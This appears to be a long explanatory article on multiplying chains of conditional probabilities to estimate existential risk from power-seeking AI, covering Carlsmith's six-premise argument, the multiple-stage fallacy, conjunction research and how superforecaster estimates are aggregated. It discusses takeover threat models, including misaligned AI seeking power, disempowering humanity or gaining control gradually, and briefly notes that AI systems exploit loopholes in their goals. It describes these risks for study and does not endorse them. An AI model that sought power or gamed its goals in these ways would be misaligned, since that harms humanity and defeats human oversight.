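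He also wrote both versions as the chance of avoiding each step. For the short one, these chances are 35%, 65% and 80%. Humanity needs to avoid only one of the steps to avoid this catastrophe, so the overall chance of avoiding it comes from adding the ways this can happen, not from multiplying the three chances. There is a 35% chance that APS systems are not feasible, a 0.65 × 0.65 = 42% chance that they are feasible but the engineering problem does not arise, and a 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.80 = 18% chance that the problem does arise but the catastrophe does not follow. The total is about 95%, which matches the short version's estimate of about a 5% chance of catastrophe.

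### How far the answer can move

Changing any one factor changes the product by the same proportion. Rohin Shah tried the chain with his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, according to the Alignment Newsletter. He then decided he had set the probability of the fourth premise too low and revised his estimate to something more like 4%, which amounts to raising that probability by about a third. He still differed from Carlsmith mainly in being more optimistic about possible remedies.

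Changing several steps at once has a much larger effect. When Carlsmith entered low-end and then high-end estimates for the premises, the result varied from about 0.1% to about 40%. Such a range doesn't require extreme estimates, since six steps at 32% each multiply to about 0.1% and six at 86% each multiply to about 40%. Carlsmith's own six estimates multiply to the same result as six at 61% each. His central estimate also moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

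He had some doubts that did not belong to any one premise. The whole story seemed to him "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such detailed visions of the future are generally wrong, which is a reason to lower the estimate. He also noted that the people he discussed AI risk with most were mainly those already worried about it. He tried to allow for both doubts in his six numbers, though only hazily, so the numbers are not purely judgements about the individual steps.

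Carlsmith's estimate rose within a year. In a March 2022 talk, published as *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, he said that he was now above 10%, and in some moods at 40% or more. He had become more worried about premises two to five especially. A note he added to the report in May 2022 also puts the risk above 10%. He did not publish new numbers for the premises, but small changes would have been enough. For example, raising each of the four probabilities by ten percentage points, from 80%, 40%, 65% and 40% to 90%, 50%, 75% and 50%, doubles the product of all the premises to 10.4%.

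Carlsmith's most recent figure is much harder to interpret because he gave no deadline, condition or chain. In November 2025, when he was about to start work at the AI company Anthropic, Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, put the probability that the technology such companies are building will destroy "the entire future of the human species" at "double-digit". This is compatible with his 2022 estimate of "above 10%", but it might also be several times higher. Part of any increase could come from dropping the 2070 deadline. The statement doesn't show which of his six premises he had changed his mind about, if any.

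The 2021 numbers are now mainly of historical interest as a forecast. The first is the most clearly outdated, because many forecasters now expect very capable AI decades before 2070. Treating the first premise as certain and changing nothing else gives 7.9%, but the other five numbers also date from April 2021, and Carlsmith had raised four of them by the following March. The method is less dated, since anyone can put new numbers into the same six steps.

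### Why the product is a lower bound

As with a single condition, the product is only a lower bound on P(C). The missing term now covers catastrophes in every future where at least one step does not happen. If the product is 5%, those futures make up the other 95%, and the chain does not limit how many of them end in catastrophe by another route.

Carlsmith gave three examples in which AI seizes power although one of his premises is false. Someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives the second premise assumes. Someone might unintentionally deploy an unsafe system that lacked the apparent appeal the third premise assumes. A system that falls short of the APS definition might also seek power. For such cases he would add "a percentage point or two" to the 5%, though he called the adjustment especially unprincipled.

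The adjustment raises the total to 6% or 7%. It implies that the risk of an AI takeover is only 1% or 2% in the futures where at least one premise is false, which make up about 95% of the total. This is a strong claim, but it matches what Carlsmith wrote. He thought the premises captured his main uncertainties, and that he would be a lot less worried, at least for the next half-century, if he learned that one of them was false. Someone who took the three examples more seriously could accept all six of his probabilities and still reach a much higher total.

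Even the 6% or 7% covers only misaligned AI that seeks power. Carlsmith deliberately left out futures in which AI gives the wrong people too much power, or in which misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe without seeking power. His figure is therefore a lower bound on existential risk from AI, and so also on existential risk from all causes.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a route that such a chain would miss. Most of their analysis concerns a sequence in which some AI-related process does serious harm, the harm spreads, attempts to stop it fail, and civilisation does not recover. But they also consider a gradual loss of control, in which people hand over more and more important decisions to AI until they cannot realistically take them back. This need not involve any sudden disaster, so it could end in permanent disempowerment without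 the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise. Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate the probability of either route. They conclude that blocking an essential step reduces the risk from that route, but that one can infer little about the overall risk until someone has examined the alternatives.

### Later chains

Other authors have divided similar arguments differently. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, grouped the steps under four headings: preconditions, misalignment, power-seeking and existential consequences. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* has five core claims. Dividing the argument is useful even without probabilities, because the evidence can vary greatly in quality from step to step. Hadshar found strong empirical evidence that AI systems exploit loopholes in the goals people give them, but the case that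 they would seek power rested more on conceptual arguments and formal proofs.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) has a chain of only three steps. Transformative AI arrives with probability p₁, it takes over with probability p₂, and its goals are misaligned with humanity's long-run flourishing with probability p₃. The paper assumes that AI poses no existential risk if transformative AI does not arrive or does not take over, so the probability of existential catastrophe from AI is exactly p₁ × p₂ × p₃. Without this assumption, the product would be only a lower bound. The assumption rules out Carlsmith's example of a less advanced system that seeks power, as well as a dictator who uses fully obedient AI to gain permanent control of the world.

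The order of the steps is unusual too. Carlsmith's chain puts the difficulty of making AI safe before takeover, whereas here p₃ is the probability that the AI is misaligned given that it has taken over. The chain rule works in either order, but the conditional probabilities differ. A misaligned AI presumably has more reason to take over than an aligned one, so misalignment should be more likely among AIs that have taken over than among transformative AIs in general. Using the general figure for p₃ would therefore make the product too low.

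A chain by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog shows how large the missing term can be. It comes from a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and Max Harms, an alignment researcher who disagrees with it, sets it out in a reply. The blogger gives the chance of escaping disaster at each of five stages:

- Nobody ever builds artificial superintelligent agents: 10%.
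- Ordinary training is enough to align them: 70%.
- If it isn't, better alignment methods are: 70%.
- If those fail as well, a near miss leads people to shut the AI down: 60%.
- If that does not happen, the AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity: 20%.

The chance of disaster is the product of the chances of not escaping at each stage, 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.80, or 2.6%. The estimate has no deadline, because Bentham's Bulldog told Harms that the first stage extends into the very distant future. As with Carlsmith's chain, the conditional estimates are much higher than the total. If people build superintelligent agents and every attempt to align them fails, the risk is 0.40 × 0.80, or 32%.

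The 2.6% covers only misaligned AI. Bentham's Bulldog gives a separate estimate of 8% for misuse, where people deliberately use AI to do something terrible. If the two do not overlap, they add up to 10.6%, and the five-stage chain accounts for about a quarter of the total.

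## Does multiplying many steps make the answer too low?

Carlsmith wrote a three-step version of his argument partly to answer the criticism that anyone can make an outcome look improbable by splitting it into enough steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, called this the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example was a forecast about an American election.

### Donald Trump's six stages

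In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of becoming the Republican candidate for president. *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the six stages Silver said Trump would have to survive: "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire" (the first two states to vote), "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of getting through each one. Multiplying 50% by itself six times gives 1.6%, or about 2%.

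By late March 2016, Trump had survived four of the six stages. By Silver's numbers for the remaining two, he had a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 74%, as Yudkowsky pointed out in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. Trump went on to win.

The win does not prove that 2% was wrong, since things with a 2% chance sometimes happen, and Yudkowsky allowed that a low starting probability might have been reasonable. The gap between 25% and 74% is better evidence against Silver's estimate, but the comparison is a little unfair to him. A forecaster in August had to average over all the ways Trump might get through four stages, from narrow escapes to easy wins, while bettors in March knew how he had got through them and which rivals were still in the race.

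Silver agreed that he had made a mistake. "We didn't just get unlucky," he wrote in May 2016, as quoted in Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*. But he did not blame multiplication. According to *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016), he thought the biggest problem was that the early figures were "subjective odds" written as percentages, with no statistical model behind them. The modern nomination process dates only from 1972, which left too little history to build a model on.

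Silver also worked out what the starting probability should have been, and got 10–12%. A reader of the forecaster Sam Wang's blog explained the method. Six or eight earlier candidates had resembled Trump, depending on how one counts, and all of them had lost. If every success rate is equally likely at the outset, the standard rule is to add one imaginary win and one imaginary loss to the record, which gives a 1/8 or 1/10 chance of winning. This estimate has no stages, and it is five or six times the original 2%. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, distrusted the new number. He thought it was high enough to reduce the embarrassment while still being credible, and doubted that Silver would have revised anything if Trump had lost.

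### Failing to update on the earlier steps

The chain rule is a theorem, so the multiplication itself cannot be the error. If the product underestimates the probability that all the steps happen, at least one of the factors must be too low. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post complained that the name "multiple-stage fallacy" is unclear on this point, because it could mean that splitting an event into stages is a fallacy or only that people often make certain mistakes when they do it.

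Yudkowsky mainly suspected that Silver's later factors were not really conditional. He thought Silver had probably pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates, when he should have pictured a Trump who had already beaten expectations four times.

For example, a forecaster might think there is a 20% chance that Trump is an exceptionally strong candidate, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, and an 80% chance that he is an ordinary outsider, with a 40% chance at each stage. His chance of passing the first stage is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 50%, the same as Silver's estimate. But each stage he passes makes it more likely that he is the strong candidate, which raises his chance of passing the next one.

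| Stage | Chance that he is a strong candidate, given his record so far | Chance that he passes this stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 36% | 58% |
| 3 | 56% | 68% |
| 4 | 74% | 77% |
| 5 | 86% | 83% |
| 6 | 94% | 87% |

The product is 11%, seven times the 1.6% that comes from using 50% at every stage. After four successes, the chance of passing the last two stages is 72%. The numbers are made up, so their closeness to Silver's revised estimate and the market's 74% is a coincidence. But they show that someone can reasonably start at 50% for the first stage without ending up at 2% for all six stages or 25% for the last two.

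People may know the rule and still fail to follow it. Yudkowsky argued that people who only imagine a surprise change their minds much less than people who see it happen. The blogger Jeff Kaufman had used a long chain of probabilities to estimate the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work for him, and Yudkowsky had called the result "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman (2016) replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that his estimates had been conditional all along, as a footnote explained. For example, he had given a low probability to the worry that simulating his brain would cost too much, because a civilisation that had got that far would very likely have cheap and powerful computers. But he agreed that it is hard to take in several imagined surprises at once, and thought this was a reason to trust such predictions less.

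*Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, by Yudkowsky's co-author Nate Soares, includes an exchange in which Carlsmith proposed a remedy. If one underlying fact links the steps, it should become a premise of its own. In Trump's case, the premise might be that he is a really effective campaigner, with a separate allowance for his winning even if he isn't. The invented forecaster's calculation has this form. Carlsmith also told Soares that he was thinking of revising the fifth of his six probabilities, because worlds where AI does a trillion dollars of damage and worlds where AI disempowers everyone might be more closely linked than he had assumed.

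### Avoiding extreme probabilities

A person can correctly condition each step on the earlier ones and still be reluctant to write down a probability as high as 95%. Six steps at 70% each multiply to 12%, while six at 90% multiply to 53%, yet either figure might seem moderately confident to someone considering one step at a time. For the product to reach 90%, the six steps would have to average more than 98%.

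Yudkowsky thought that people who have read about overconfidence are especially likely to set the probability of each step too low. To match the market in March 2016, a forecaster had to give Trump something like a 90% chance of collecting enough delegates and an 80% chance of then being nominated by the convention. Without the market as support, those numbers would have seemed overconfident. He added that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages, and that each extra stage lowers the product if people keep giving middling probabilities.

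Soares applied this to Carlsmith's report, worrying that its probabilities were "mostly an exercise in deploying the multi-stage fallacy". If people who are trying to look reasonably uncertain give about 50% at each of n steps, the product will be about 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% is between these two figures, close to their geometric mean.

The coincidence is weak evidence. Carlsmith's six probabilities ranged from 40% to 95%, and his reasons for each had nothing to do with looking uncertain. If the number of steps had determined the result, cutting them from six to three should have made it eight times higher, but it barely changed. However, Carlsmith deliberately made the two versions consistent, and he said the shorter one did little to remove the bias because he was already used to thinking in six premises. A proper test would need people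 who had seen only one version.

Soares tried both versions himself. His quick estimates for the three-step version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He predicted that six steps would give him a lower answer, and they did, even though he was on guard against the effect. His six estimates were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He regarded both results as too low. These are one person's rough figures, so they are only weak evidence that adding steps lowers the answer.

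Psychologists have found a similar effect called partition dependence. People who know little about a question tend to start by giving every option an equal share of the probability, which *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* describes as an ignorance prior. Their answers therefore depend on how many options the question suggests. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* describes an experiment on which day of the coming week would be hottest. People's estimates for Sunday leaned towards 1/2 when they were asked whether Sunday would be hotter than any other day, but towards 1/7 when they were asked which day would be hottest. Similarly, equal shares would give Trump a 1/2 chance if the question is whether he will be nominated, 1/16 if it is which of sixteen candidates will be nominated, and 1/64 if the nomination is divided into six yes-or-no stages.

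This bias can also make the product of a chain too high. A pull towards 50% lowers the estimates for likely steps and raises the estimates for unlikely ones. If the correct probability at each of six steps were 20% and a cautious forecaster wrote 35%, the product would be nearly thirty times too high. The same bias may affect someone who asks directly whether AI will destroy humanity's potential by 2070, because that is also a yes-or-no question. If the true risk is 1%, the pull would make the answer too high.

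Carlsmith defended his method by arguing that compressing an argument into very few premises, or guessing the conclusion directly, can hide how many separate conditions must hold for the conclusion to be true. He added that a possible bias in one method of estimation does not show that another is better. In his exchange with Soares, he gave the example of someone predicting that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. The parts of that prediction are nearly independent, so anyone who refused to multiply their probabilities would badly overestimate how likely it is. He thought a good argument has as many steps as the subject requires and no more. For AI, he put the minimum at about three, because AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and humanity has to fail to solve it.

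### Ignoring other routes

Finally, Yudkowsky complained that people treat every listed step as necessary when the outcome could happen another way. He did not think this had mattered much in Silver's case.

The size of the error depends on how likely the outcome is when at least one step fails. With six steps at 70% each, there is about a 12% chance that all of them happen and an 88% chance that at least one fails. If the outcome still has a 10% chance when a step fails, that adds 8.8 percentage points, and the total is about 21% instead of 12%. If it has a 1% chance, that adds less than one point.

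Kaufman thought his cryonics estimate was close to the second case. He saw one main path from freezing to revival, which was to scan the brain and simulate it, and he put the chance of reviving the body directly at under 0.1%. Carlsmith thought something similar about AI. He told Soares that some of his own premises, such as a trillion dollars of damage, would be true in basically any version of this kind of catastrophe, and he doubted that futures with a false premise made up anything close to half of the risk. Soares also gave some probability to catastrophes that did not fit the premises, mostly from accidental deployments and odd violations of individual clauses.

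### Do opinions about the steps move together?

Much of the later debate has been about how closely the steps are linked. AronT (2023) argued in *Multiple stages of fallacy*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, that multiplying stages gives answers that are systematically too low, mainly because people underestimate these links. AronT was about 75% confident of this, and thought that other critics had overstated the importance of alternative routes.

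For its illustration, the post used the probabilities that most of the reviewers of Carlsmith's report had given for his six premises. For each of the 15 pairs of premises, AronT calculated whether reviewers who gave a high probability to one premise also tended to give a high probability to the other. The correlation was positive for 13 pairs. If each sign were decided by a coin toss, 13 or more would be positive about 0.4% of the time.

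AronT warned readers, with good reason, to put almost no trust in this calculation. The fifteen correlations all come from the same few people, so they are not independent. Only eleven reviewers had usable numbers, and one of those had left out a premise. Soares's numbers were for the three-step version, so AronT filled in five of his six by splitting each of two 95% estimates evenly across several premises, which made all five very high. At the other extreme, one reviewer's numbers multiplied to about 0.00002%. Without Soares and that reviewer, 11 of the 15 correlations are positive, so the pattern weakens but does not disappear.

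Even in a much larger sample, correlations between the steps would not show whether any reviewer had failed to condition. Suppose one reviewer gives 90% at every step and another gives 30% at every step. Their answers are perfectly correlated, but both may have conditioned correctly on the earlier steps and simply disagree about how dangerous AI is. The correlations could also be zero even if every reviewer forgot to condition. Detecting the mistake would require comparing a person's estimate of a later step with what the same person believes once the earlier steps have actually happened.

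The correlations matter more to a reader who has not decided which reviewers to believe. They suggest that a reviewer's six answers partly reflect one general outlook, such as doubt that governments and companies respond well to danger. If the first three premises came true, that would be some evidence for the outlook of the reviewers who had expected them, and so a reason to move towards their estimates for the other three.

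AronT considered this the most important part of the problem. People usually build a chain like Carlsmith's because somebody else already believes the conclusion. As the steps come true, that person gains credibility, even if nobody can say exactly what they understood better. AronT compared this to a trader who loses money on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. The trader may have had unrelated reasons for the three bets, but should still hesitate before betting against the market on Boeing on Thursday. Carlsmith had come to a similar view when Soares pressed him. The difficulty of alignment and the date of advanced AI seemed to him largely separate facts about the world, and the best link he could find between them was the possibility that "Eliezer is right about stuff".

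### Survival as a chain

Soares objected that the bias remained when Carlsmith restated his argument as the chance of avoiding each step. Humanity needs to avoid only one step to survive, so middling probabilities push the chance of survival towards 63/64. Soares wanted a version in which survival requires several things to go right.

Soares's example had three requirements for surviving to 2070: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%. Multiplying them gives a 22.5% chance of survival and a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Soares stressed that these were not his own numbers. The example shows that giving each step a cautious probability can produce a very high or a very low risk, depending on whether survival or catastrophe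 requires every step.

Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that survival needs all three. People might manage with less than 20 years, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. Soares's product, 22.5%, is the total chance of survival only if each requirement is necessary. If survival is certain when all three hold and has a 40% chance otherwise, the total is 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.4, or 53.5%.

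Eli Lifland, who organised Samotsvety's forecast and also reviewed the report, had a similar complaint. He thought Carlsmith's premises encouraged readers to ask whether one system or a small group of systems would go wrong, which makes it easy to forget how many developers there might be. He wanted people to estimate the chance of reaching a state in which nobody, anywhere, deploys a system that disempowers humanity, much as players of a strategy board game think about which positions would make a win nearly certain. His own six probabilities multiplied to 30%, and he put the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35–40%.

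Carlsmith agreed that such a state was important but thought that estimating the chance of a good future would bring in too much else, including the misuse of AI and disasters unrelated to it. Lifland's narrower question avoids most of that problem. It also lets someone who estimates both the chance of catastrophe and the chance of reaching safety check whether the two are compatible.

Counting many developers can make the answer too high. Imagine twenty companies, each with a 5% chance of losing control of a dangerous system. Adding the chances gives 100%, which is wrong because it counts futures with several failures more than once. If the companies' failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If all twenty use the same training method, and it either works for everyone or fails for everyone, the chance is only 5%. A forecaster who ignores links like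 this between events will tend to underestimate the chance that every step in a chain happens and overestimate the chance that at least one event on a list happens.

Small errors also build up when people add the probabilities of separate routes to disaster. If ten mutually exclusive routes each have a true probability of 1%, and a worried forecaster gives each of them 3%, the total comes to 30% instead of 10%. Few people publish a sum like this, but claiming that there are very many ways for things to go wrong can also make an estimate too high.

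### What psychologists have found

The best-known experiments on combined events found that people judge them too likely. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people break the rule that A and B together can never be more probable than A alone. Participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about social justice as a student, and judged whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. *A Unified Theory of Human Judgements and Decision-Making under Uncertainty* reports that 85% chose the second answer, which breaks this rule.

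Some of them may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. *Conjunction Fallacy* describes a version for professional forecasters that ruled this out. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations, and gave higher estimates. Each group saw only one statement, so nobody could have read the shorter one as "a suspension but no invasion".

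One explanation is that people average when they should multiply. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* cites several studies in which people seemed to combine the probabilities of the parts as a weighted average, which can never be lower than the probability of the least likely part. *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013) reports two experiments on reducing the error. More experience with the separate events brought people's estimates more into line with the true probabilities but left them too high overall. Memory aids that kept the separate probabilities in view did reduce the overestimation.

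These results favour writing the steps down and multiplying them, at least over judging a detailed story as a whole. They also suggest that a chain of steps could make its conclusion seem more likely than it is. Carlsmith's premises form a coherent story with a cause for every event, which may make each step more believable.

*Support Theory* (1994), by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, proposed that the judged probability of an event depends on how someone describes it. Splitting a hypothesis into specific possibilities, which psychologists call unpacking, raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative lowers it. For example, "death from any natural cause" should seem less likely than "death from heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause", although both phrases describe the same event.

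In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues tested the theory on physicians using brief clinical cases. *Medicine in words and numbers* reports a similar test with three cases. Some participants saw a short list of two named diagnoses and "other", while others saw a longer list that split "other" into specific diagnoses. The probabilities for each case should have added up to 100%, but they exceeded it even with the short lists, and the excess was significantly larger with the long lists in all three cases.

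For existential risk, this implies that listing ten ways AI could take over will tend to raise people's estimates, and listing ten ways to stop it will tend to lower them. It does not imply that a chain raises them, because unpacking splits an event into alternatives, any one of which would be enough, whereas a chain splits it into steps that must all happen. Nor did participants in the Linda experiments estimate a series of conditional probabilities for someone else to multiply. The findings on partition dependence come closer to the multiple-stage charge, because they show how the form of a question affects the answer.

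### Whether chains forecast badly

Neither Yudkowsky nor his critics have shown that multiplying many steps gives systematically low forecasts. His post offered two examples, Silver's forecast about Trump and cryonics. Silver's forecast failed, but it would probably not have become the standard example if Trump had lost, and nobody yet knows whether cryonics will work. AronT, who believes that multiplying many steps makes forecasts too low, had seen several people claim that experience supports this but had found no good evidence that it does.

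The evidence in favour of multiplying steps is also thin. Kaufman pointed out that businesses routinely estimate what share of visitors will buy something by multiplying the rates at each step, and said that this works much better than guessing the overall rate. But a business can measure how many of the people who reached one step went on to the next, so its later rates are automatically conditional. Someone estimating the fifth step towards an AI catastrophe has no such record, and has to imagine that the first four have happened. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, someone who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters there broke questions into stages "all the time". If so, skilled forecasters find the method useful, but that doesn't show how much their answers would have differed without it.

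A proper test would randomly assign forecasters to estimate the same events either directly or in varying numbers of steps, and score them once the outcomes were known. It would need many questions, including some where the unlikely outcome occurred. Such a test could show how much people's answers depend on the number of steps, and whether training them to estimate each step as if the earlier ones had happened helps. It would be less informative about existential catastrophe, because forecasters who do well on elections might still find it much harder to imagine a world in which several unprecedented things had already happened.

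## What happens when the steps are uncertain or many forecasters are combined?

When several people estimate the same chain of premises, the method used to combine their answers into one number can change the result severalfold. In May 2023, Good Judgment's panel of superforecasters put the chance that all six of Carlsmith's premises are true at 1%. Multiplying the panel's estimates for the separate premises gives 0.2%.

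### The superforecasters' answers

Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer at the time, recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment for superforecasters to review his report. Twenty-one of them, including ten experts in AI, gave their probabilities in September 2022, each working alone. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they could challenge each other and revise their answers, and other superforecasters could join. It reopened the questions for a final round in May 2023 and took the median of everyone's latest forecast.

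| Premise, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith, 2021 | Median, September 2022 | Median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Nearly all of humanity disempowered | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
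| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall answer | about 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The panel and Carlsmith nearly agree through the fourth premise. The panel's May medians imply a 10% chance that power-seeking AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, and Carlsmith's numbers imply 13.5%. But the panel thought people would almost always stop the AI from going on to disempower humanity. Its medians imply a 0.5% chance of disempowerment, about a tenth of Carlsmith's 5.4%.

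Carlsmith moved only a little way towards the panel. The written reviews had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how much to defer to superforecasters on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. Three of the 21 gave the first premise 10% or less in 2022, which now looks too low. But treating that premise as certain would raise the May product only from 0.21% to 0.26%.

### Why the two totals differ

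When several forecasters each multiply the probabilities of a series of steps, the median of their totals usually differs from the product of the median for each step. Suppose three forecasters give two steps probabilities of (90%, 20%), (20%, 90%) and (20%, 20%). The median for each step is 20%, and 20% of 20% is 4%. But the forecasters' totals are 18%, 18% and 4%, with a median of 18%. The results differ because two of the three forecasters think one step is likely but disagree about which, so each step gets only one high estimate, which doesn't raise its median.

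The product of the medians can also be higher than the median total. If three forecasters answer (10%, 90%), (90%, 10%) and (90%, 90%) for two steps, the medians multiply to 81%, while the median total is 9%. The September answers had this pattern. One superforecaster gave the fourth premise a probability of 0.001%, and another gave the fifth 0.1%. Such an answer makes that person's total tiny but barely moves the median for the step. The product of the medians was therefore 0.9%, three times the median overall answer. By May, the median overall answer was about five times the product.

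Some forecasters also gave overall answers that did not match the product of their own step probabilities. Most of the September answers are consistent, but one AI expert's six probabilities multiply to 0.007%, while the expert's overall answer was 5%. Another's multiply to 0.4%, with an overall answer of 15%. They may have counted catastrophes that happen by other routes. They may also have distrusted the multiplication, since the survey mentioned the multiple-stage fallacy and included a question about whether a direct estimate would have been different.

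The 1% is the better summary of what the panel believed about the conclusion, because it is the median of answers to that question. The six medians are more useful for finding where the panel disagreed with Carlsmith. Their product, 0.2%, need not be anyone's opinion. (The panel's separate questions about AGI give a higher figure again, 2.4%, but with a deadline of 2200.)

### The sixth premise

The panel gave a 40% probability to the last premise, that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe if it happened. This lowers the product from 0.52% to 0.21%, removing more than half of the possible risk. Carlsmith's 95% would lower it only to 0.50%.

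How bad it would be for humans to lose control of their future is partly a factual question, since it depends on what the AI systems would do with their power. Carlsmith thought it was largely a matter of philosophy and ethics, and gave this as another reason not to defer to forecasters. A good record of predicting elections doesn't show that a forecaster is right about how bad that loss would be.

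The superforecasters were also split in a way the median doesn't show. Of the 20 who gave a usable number in September, nine answered 95% or more and seven answered 20% or less. Six of those seven were AI experts. The median of 76.5% fell between the two groups, where there were only four answers. A reader with a firm view on the moral question can take the chance of disempowerment from the first five premises and multiply it by their own number.

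### The covariance rule

Means follow a simpler rule than medians. Suppose three forecasters give two steps (10%, 10%), (50%, 50%) and (90%, 90%). The mean for each step is 50%, and the product of the means is 25%. The forecasters' own totals are 1%, 25% and 81%, and the mean of those is about 36%. For any two quantities X and Y,

mean of XY = (mean of X) × (mean of Y) + covariance of X and Y.

The covariance measures whether X and Y tend to be high together. It is the average, across forecasters, of each forecaster's difference from the mean on X multiplied by their difference from the mean on Y. Here that is (−0.4 × −0.4 + 0 + 0.4 × 0.4) / 3, or about 0.107, which is the difference between 25% and 36%. If the forecasters had answered (10%, 90%), (50%, 50%) and (90%, 10%), the covariance would be −0.107 and the mean total about 14%. For a longer chain, one can apply the rule repeatedly,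 with the product of the steps so far as X and the next step as Y.

The rule also applies to one person who is unsure which of the three forecasters is right. If this person gives each of them a one in three chance, the probability of both steps is 36%. The first step has a 50% chance. If it happens, the forecaster who expected it is more likely to be right, so the chance of the second step rises to 71%. Multiplying 50% by 71% gives the same 36%. Someone who used 50% for both steps would make the mistake that Yudkowsky suspected in Silver's forecast.

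Twenty of the superforecasters gave a number for every premise in September. The product of their mean answers is 0.9%, while the mean of their individual products is 1.5%. The difference comes from people who gave high answers for several premises, a pattern that also appeared weakly among the earlier reviewers of Carlsmith's report. Three of the 20 account for about 90% of the 1.5% mean. The median of the individual products is only 0.14%, and the mean of the 18 overall answers that were plain numbers is 2.6%. The highest of these four summaries of one group in one month is nearly twenty times the lowest.

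### "Dissolving" AI risk

Alex Bates (2022), in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argued that single numbers like these are the wrong way to present the risk. Bates borrowed a method from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord about why humans have seen no signs of alien civilisations. An average can be a poor guide to what one will observe. If a coin toss had decided between ten billion civilisations and none, the average would be five billion, but nobody should be surprised to see none.

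To apply this to AI, Bates surveyed 42 readers of three online communities with an interest in AI risk. Bates adapted Carlsmith's chain to the Future Fund's question about loss of control by taking the invention of AGI as given, dropping the 2070 deadline, and adding a step at which nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task. The average answers for the steps ranged from 57% to 97%, and their product was 18.7%. Respondents' direct estimates of the conclusion averaged 23.2%.

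A computer then built 5,000 artificial forecasts. For each one, it picked a random respondent's answer to the first step, another random answer to the second step, and so on, and multiplied them. The headline figure was the geometric mean of these forecasts, 1.6%. Their median was just under 3% and their simple mean was 9.65%. Around 5% of them were 50% or higher.

Many of the results are low because a product of probabilities can never be higher than its smallest factor. Four draws of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a draw of 100% at the sixth step leaves that total unchanged. The more widely opinions vary, the more often at least one draw is very low. When Bates varied Carlsmith's six numbers by no more than 1%, the results stayed close to Carlsmith's total.

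Drawing each step separately also removes the covariance between steps, because a pessimist's answer to one step is no more likely to be combined with the same person's answer to the next than with anyone else's. The simple mean of the artificial forecasts (9.65%) was therefore close to the product of the mean answers (9.74%). Keeping each respondent's six answers together gives a simple mean of about 17.3% and a geometric mean of about 2.3%. Bates had named correlated steps as a main weakness of the method. After calculating these figures at a reader's suggestion, Bates accepted that ignoring the correlations might roughly halve the result, but thought that error tolerable when the uncertainty spans a factor of ten or more.

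The headline figure was also sensitive to a few very low answers. After a reader suggested removing outliers, Bates dropped the lowest tenth of the estimates, and the geometric mean rose to about 7%.

### Which average is a probability?

The essay's geometric mean is an average of odds. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying these odds, taking the square root and converting back to a probability gives 3.2%, compared with a simple mean of 5.5%. The geometric mean of odds gives more weight to answers near 0% or 100%. It raised the essay's total when Bates used it at each step, where many answers were close to 100%, and lowered the total when Bates used it on the final results, most of which were close to zero.

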